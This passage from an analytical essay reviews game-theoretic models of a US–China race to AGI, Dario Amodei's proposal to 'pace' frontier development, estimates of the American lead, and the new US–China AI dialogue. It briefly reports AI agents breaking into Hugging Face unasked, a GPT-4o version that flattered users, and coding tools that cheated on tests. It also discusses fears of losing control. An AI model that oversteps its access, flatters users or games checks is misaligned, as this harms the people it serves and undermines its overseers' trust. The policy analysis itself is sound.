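In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence safely, so "pausing" is closer to very careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present their result as support for a moratorium, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. Polls are weak evidence of the value a government would put on C in a contest with a rival. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

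### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced, so promises of restraint do little unless someone can enforce them. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, so good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to prevent a race.

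A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, shows how the same race can be either. Two equal countries each choose careful or accelerated development of AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents misuse, war or loss of control. Accelerating alone is therefore worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

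(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, the race is a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before subtracting c. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and end up with 5 each, when they could have had 6 each if neither had accelerated. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, since it would lose c either way.

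That last step depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates all of the danger. If a second accelerating country added as much danger as the first, then whenever c was above 1.6, each country would prefer to be careful whatever its rival did, and the trust problem would disappear. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from less advanced AI. Both start out careful, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose c is 1 and a country earns 1 a round if both are careful, 0.8 if both accelerate, 1.5 if only it accelerates and 0.5 if only its rival does.

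| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of staying careful | Value of breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| 80% | 6.25 | 6.62 |

The threat of punishment works only if there is likely to be time to carry it out, so an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could break down as AGI gets close. For an agreement to hold, the countries must also be able to detect cheating, and they must be better off when both are careful than when both accelerate. That last condition is doubtful, because companies whose products improve faster may well earn more.

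*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. The two countries start out equal in the 2025 report, so that report cannot show how a larger lead affects risk-taking.

Katzke and Futerman claim that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They give each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (Their printed table fits this description only if the second state's payoff comes first in each pair.) They defend the low payoffs for racing by arguing that the assumptions usually used to justify a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. It would also have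 to improve extremely fast to outrun every rival, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Yet the same paper gives an example in which a state that fears losing control still races. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to less than 10 would reverse the decision. In this example, restraint depends on what one government believes about the other, as Katzke and Futerman say, but fear of losing control is not enough to produce it.

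*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes the opposite, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it considers defeat an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. The formula includes no shared disaster, so a country can never gain by restraining itself. In RAND's terms, this sets c to zero, while Katzke and Futerman make it very large, and neither paper measures it.

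### What the models leave open

In the models that include a shared disaster, states take fewer risks when they fear the disaster more and value winning less. Armstrong and Roussel, with their colleagues, agree that a large enough lead lets the leader be careful. All of the models assume that taking more care slows development. Abraham and colleagues mention that this assumption could fail if rushed development causes small accidents and the public backlash slows the country down.

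None of these papers fits its model to data on how states have behaved. Most of their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable measure of hostility or of how much a government values superintelligence. The models also treat each country as one decision-maker, as the simplest bargaining models of war do.

The effect of knowing a rival's progress is the clearest example of a result that depends on a model's assumptions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms can speed up or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and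 at levels in between, either racing or restraint can last. Under restraint, the follower always races, while the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. If firms can hide new models for a while, a firm that breaks its restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The two results conflict because teams in the older model choose once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for a long race. The older result is probably better for the final stage of a race, if nobody has time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

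### Whether speed or a long wait is more dangerous

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if others do. The time spent on outside testing has fallen from months to days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better procedures could explain part of this drop, but then companies should also be fixing more known problems before release, and he thinks they are not. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and users reported that AI coding tools cheated on programming problems.

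These examples support his claim about commercial pressure, but they do not show that competition with China caused it. They are also minor compared with the disasters he fears, such as a "flash war" in which automated military systems escalate a conflict before people can stop them.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which governments know that AGI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this uncertain period before AGI. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon.

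Kreps defends speed on the assumption that governments can see published test results and roughly how much compute a rival is using. She admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. This assumption of openness is the weakest part of her argument, because a close race gives both sides more reason to hide their progress. The editors of the collection raise the same doubt. In a fast and secret race, states would rush development, as Brundage fears, while knowing little about their rivals, as Kreps fears.

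They also disagree about how much time is left. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long uncertain period that faster development could shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, going faster would shorten the wait only a little and would mainly take time away from safety work.

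## Using a lead to slow down, and whether both governments are racing

In most of these models, a leader that is far enough ahead has time to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned that idea into a proposal in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which he calls *pacing*. Companies would still train new models, but they would spend more time making each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so.

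Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He supports one now for two reasons. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. Public test scores did not clearly show such an acceleration by that September, though Amodei can also see models that the public cannot. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

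His plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its competitors decide. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. China matters most for the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them.

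### How long a leader could slow down

If a leader six months ahead stops improving its models and its rival keeps its usual pace, the rival catches up after six months. If the leader works at half speed instead, the rival catches up after a year, when the leader is six months behind its original schedule. Either way, the leader can delay its work by six months before losing its lead. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, but most measurements put American models only six or seven months ahead. A delay of a year or two would require a larger lead or a slower rival.

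The rival might slow down without meaning to if it depends on copying the leader. Suppose a share k of the rival's progress comes from the leader's work, and this part slows down exactly as much as the leader does. If the leader works at a fraction s of its normal speed, the rival works at (1 − k) + ks, so the gap closes by (1 − k)(1 − s) months each month. The leader falls behind its own schedule by 1 − s months each month. The longest delay before the rival draws level is therefore

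delay = lead ÷ (1 − k),

however sharply the leader slows down.

| Share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader | Longest delay with a six-month lead | Longest delay if the leader keeps three months of its lead |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 months | 3 months |
| one third | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| one half | 12 months | 6 months |
| three quarters | 24 months | 12 months |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the rival could keep learning from models the leader had already released. The rival would slow down fully only once it had little left to copy.

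To estimate how much China depends on the United States, ChinaTalk uses a finding by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap. Chinese companies also save money by waiting, since training data often costs far less a few months after American companies buy it. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies might therefore need seven to 14 months to catch up, depending on how much they could still learn from existing models.

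The same estimate suggests that limits on computing power would shorten the American lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American computing power shortens the lead by about three months (16 is four doublings, and 13 ÷ 4 is 3.25). American companies could give up half their computing power and keep roughly half of a seven-month lead. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is scarce, so these numbers could be well off.

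ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or even grow. But the rule would not slow development, because American companies could still use their most capable models internally to help build the next ones, the process Amodei worries about most.

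Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei, who announced the delay in a second essay on 30 November, called it "very substantial" because he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But a delay at one company reduces the national lead only if no other American company is equally far ahead, and Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

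During a new frontier model's first 14 days, Anthropic also bars it from helping to develop future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait stretched a six-month development cycle to nine months, companies would work at two thirds of their normal speed, and a rival at full speed would close a six-month gap in 18 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such laws would let established companies write rules that keep out competitors. He also says Amodei does not explain who would control the regulator.

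### How large a lead is enough

Amodei wants democracies to make their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down, and "get ahead first" would become a permanent argument against regulation.

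Qian thinks fear keeps moving the target. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage that might soon let China catch up. She examines six supposed advantages and considers each claim either irrelevant or ill-informed. They are China's commercial success, the wide use of its open-weight models, the spread of AI through its economy, and three resources that go into AI development:

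- **Talent.** Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and most of them stay there. At the end of that year DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, so companies in both countries learn mostly from the same Western pages. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their data to themselves.

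Raw data has also become less important. Qian cites an estimate that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, used 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to use 7 per cent by late 2026. Later stages use specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

Her evidence is convincing for a slowdown of about a year, since China could not build a competitive chip industry in that time, but it is less convincing for a slowdown of many years. She also takes Epoch's index to show that China is nowhere close to catching up, which is a strong description of a lag of some months.

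The usual reply is that nobody can measure a rival's progress precisely, so a careful government should keep a margin. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". By Epoch's scores, the gap has ranged from about three to eight months since January 2025. If a government believed it was six months ahead but was only three months ahead, a six-month pause would leave it three months behind.

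This is a good reason to keep three months in reserve, but it doesn't justify an unlimited lead. In the last column of the table, the leader keeps a three-month margin and can still delay by three to 12 months. Qian's criticism therefore applies to anyone who asks for a margin without saying how large it should be.

The right margin also depends on how much harm a short Chinese lead would do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A two-month Chinese lead would matter much more for cyber operations than for weapons that take years to develop. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might consider sabotage if the American lead grew large enough to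 make Americans feel safe.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and widening its lead through chip controls. Drawing on the model by Roussel and colleagues, it argues that a trailing state stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The model's results mostly support this, but in the model a trailing state is also less likely to win by racing the further behind it is. Chip controls might therefore leave China just as willing to take risks but make those risks less dangerous to everyone else.

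### What the American government says it wants

For years, American officials have described AI as a contest, though not always as a race to AGI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but that this was no longer enough and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He was talking about technologies such as advanced chips, and the first export controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. Qian objects that Sullivan's policy set no upper limit on the lead.

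In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with AGI as the goal. But the commission can only advise Congress, and the government did not set up such a programme. The closest thing is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research.

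America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of its measures would make it easier to build data centres, spread AI through the economy and government, and sell American technology abroad. It sets no date for AGI and creates no project to build it, leaving that work to companies, which the government tries to help.

In September 2026 Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. He stressed the importance of keeping the American lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. In November Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but he also called for care, according to VOA's *US, China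 leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

These statements make it hard to deny that the American government thinks it is in a race, but its actions are less consistent with that belief. It has allowed Nvidia to sell China some H200 chips under licence, which would be strange if it expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world and thought China was only months behind. Trump may care more about trade, or he may expect the United States to win anyway.

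### What Chinese officials, companies and scholars say

China's government also wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its more recent targets concern how widely AI is used. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials could meet those targets with models somewhat worse than American ones.

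Official Chinese documents sometimes mention AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development and risks of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", such as an ordinary chatbot, so the same sentence can read as a call to race to AGI or as industrial policy, depending on the translation.

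ABC News reports that Chinese leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also global rules. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as tools that could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software. These risks give China a reason to want strong AI of its own, but they also give the Communist Party a reason to fear AI it does not control.

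Chinese company leaders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Like similar statements by American chief executives, these also help attract investors and staff, which makes them less reliable as evidence.

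Chinese scholars disagree with each other. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, urged the government to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but he doubts that large language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has joined Western scientists in calling for international limits on dangerous AI.

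The American essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as a deliberate "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind America's, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. The essay argues that Chinese leaders would not be so calm about that gap if they believed in superintelligence. This is an outsider's inference, but Chinese policy offers some support for it. In 2025 the government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, whereas a government that expected AGI to be decisive within two or three years would probably have wanted every chip it could get. Most leading Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, which fits poorly with seeking sole control of AGI.

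### Whether the race is mostly rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the supposed race between the United States and China to AGI is largely a story told in the United States. He sees little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, but argues that believing in a race could start one. American officials who believe in it weaken safety rules and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials then see a rival seeking dominance, and may start the crash programme that Americans feared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could discourage safety work and cooperation even if nobody was racing yet.

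This argument has some historical support, since the United States built missiles faster because it feared a missile gap that did not exist. The New Indian Express adds that statements such as "whoever wins AI, wins" imply that coming second is worthless. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that belief makes it hardest for two equal states to agree to pause.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay shows how the process might begin. Amodei proposed slowing down American companies, but he also wanted to limit China's access to chips. The state-run newspaper Global Times concentrated on the chip limits. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes it as calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The article is hostile, but it does not show that China has started a crash programme.

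There are good objections to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Companies in both countries say they are trying to build AGI, and they compete for customers whatever governments call the contest. China's government could support its companies' efforts without announcing an AGI programme, or it could run one in secret. It might also start racing quickly once AGI looked close, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already have the necessary staff. A government that waits for proof that China is racing might therefore get it too late. Some of China's response to American policy would have happened anyway, since China began investing heavily in its own chips years before the export controls.

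How much of the race is real depends partly on what counts as racing. If racing requires a state programme to build AGI, neither government is known to be racing. If it is enough to help companies that are trying to build AGI and to insist on staying ahead, the United States clearly is. China also helps such companies, but it does not obviously insist on staying ahead, because its official targets stress the use of AI and its companies have mostly followed. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubt that both governments are racing to AGI is therefore better supported than a claim that the whole contest is a fiction would be.

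### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

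ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name they give the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name is not evidence that the two countries have begun negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

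The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggests including cases where an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover only serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could be most useful when a government can't tell whether an attack came from a runaway AI system or from its rival's army. But the rival would have to admit that it had lost control of a system, and the government that was attacked would have to believe it.

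In November Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. He warned at the same time that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met again that month at the Shenzhen summit, where Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Доналд Тръмп*.

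Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had publicly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more decisions, but neither government has published an explanation of what it means. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might count as taking part. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

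None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Amodei proposes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

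Chris McGuire, the former official who studied Huawei's chip output, thinks the September summit's results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. He told a panel quoted by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still expects the dialogue to help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.
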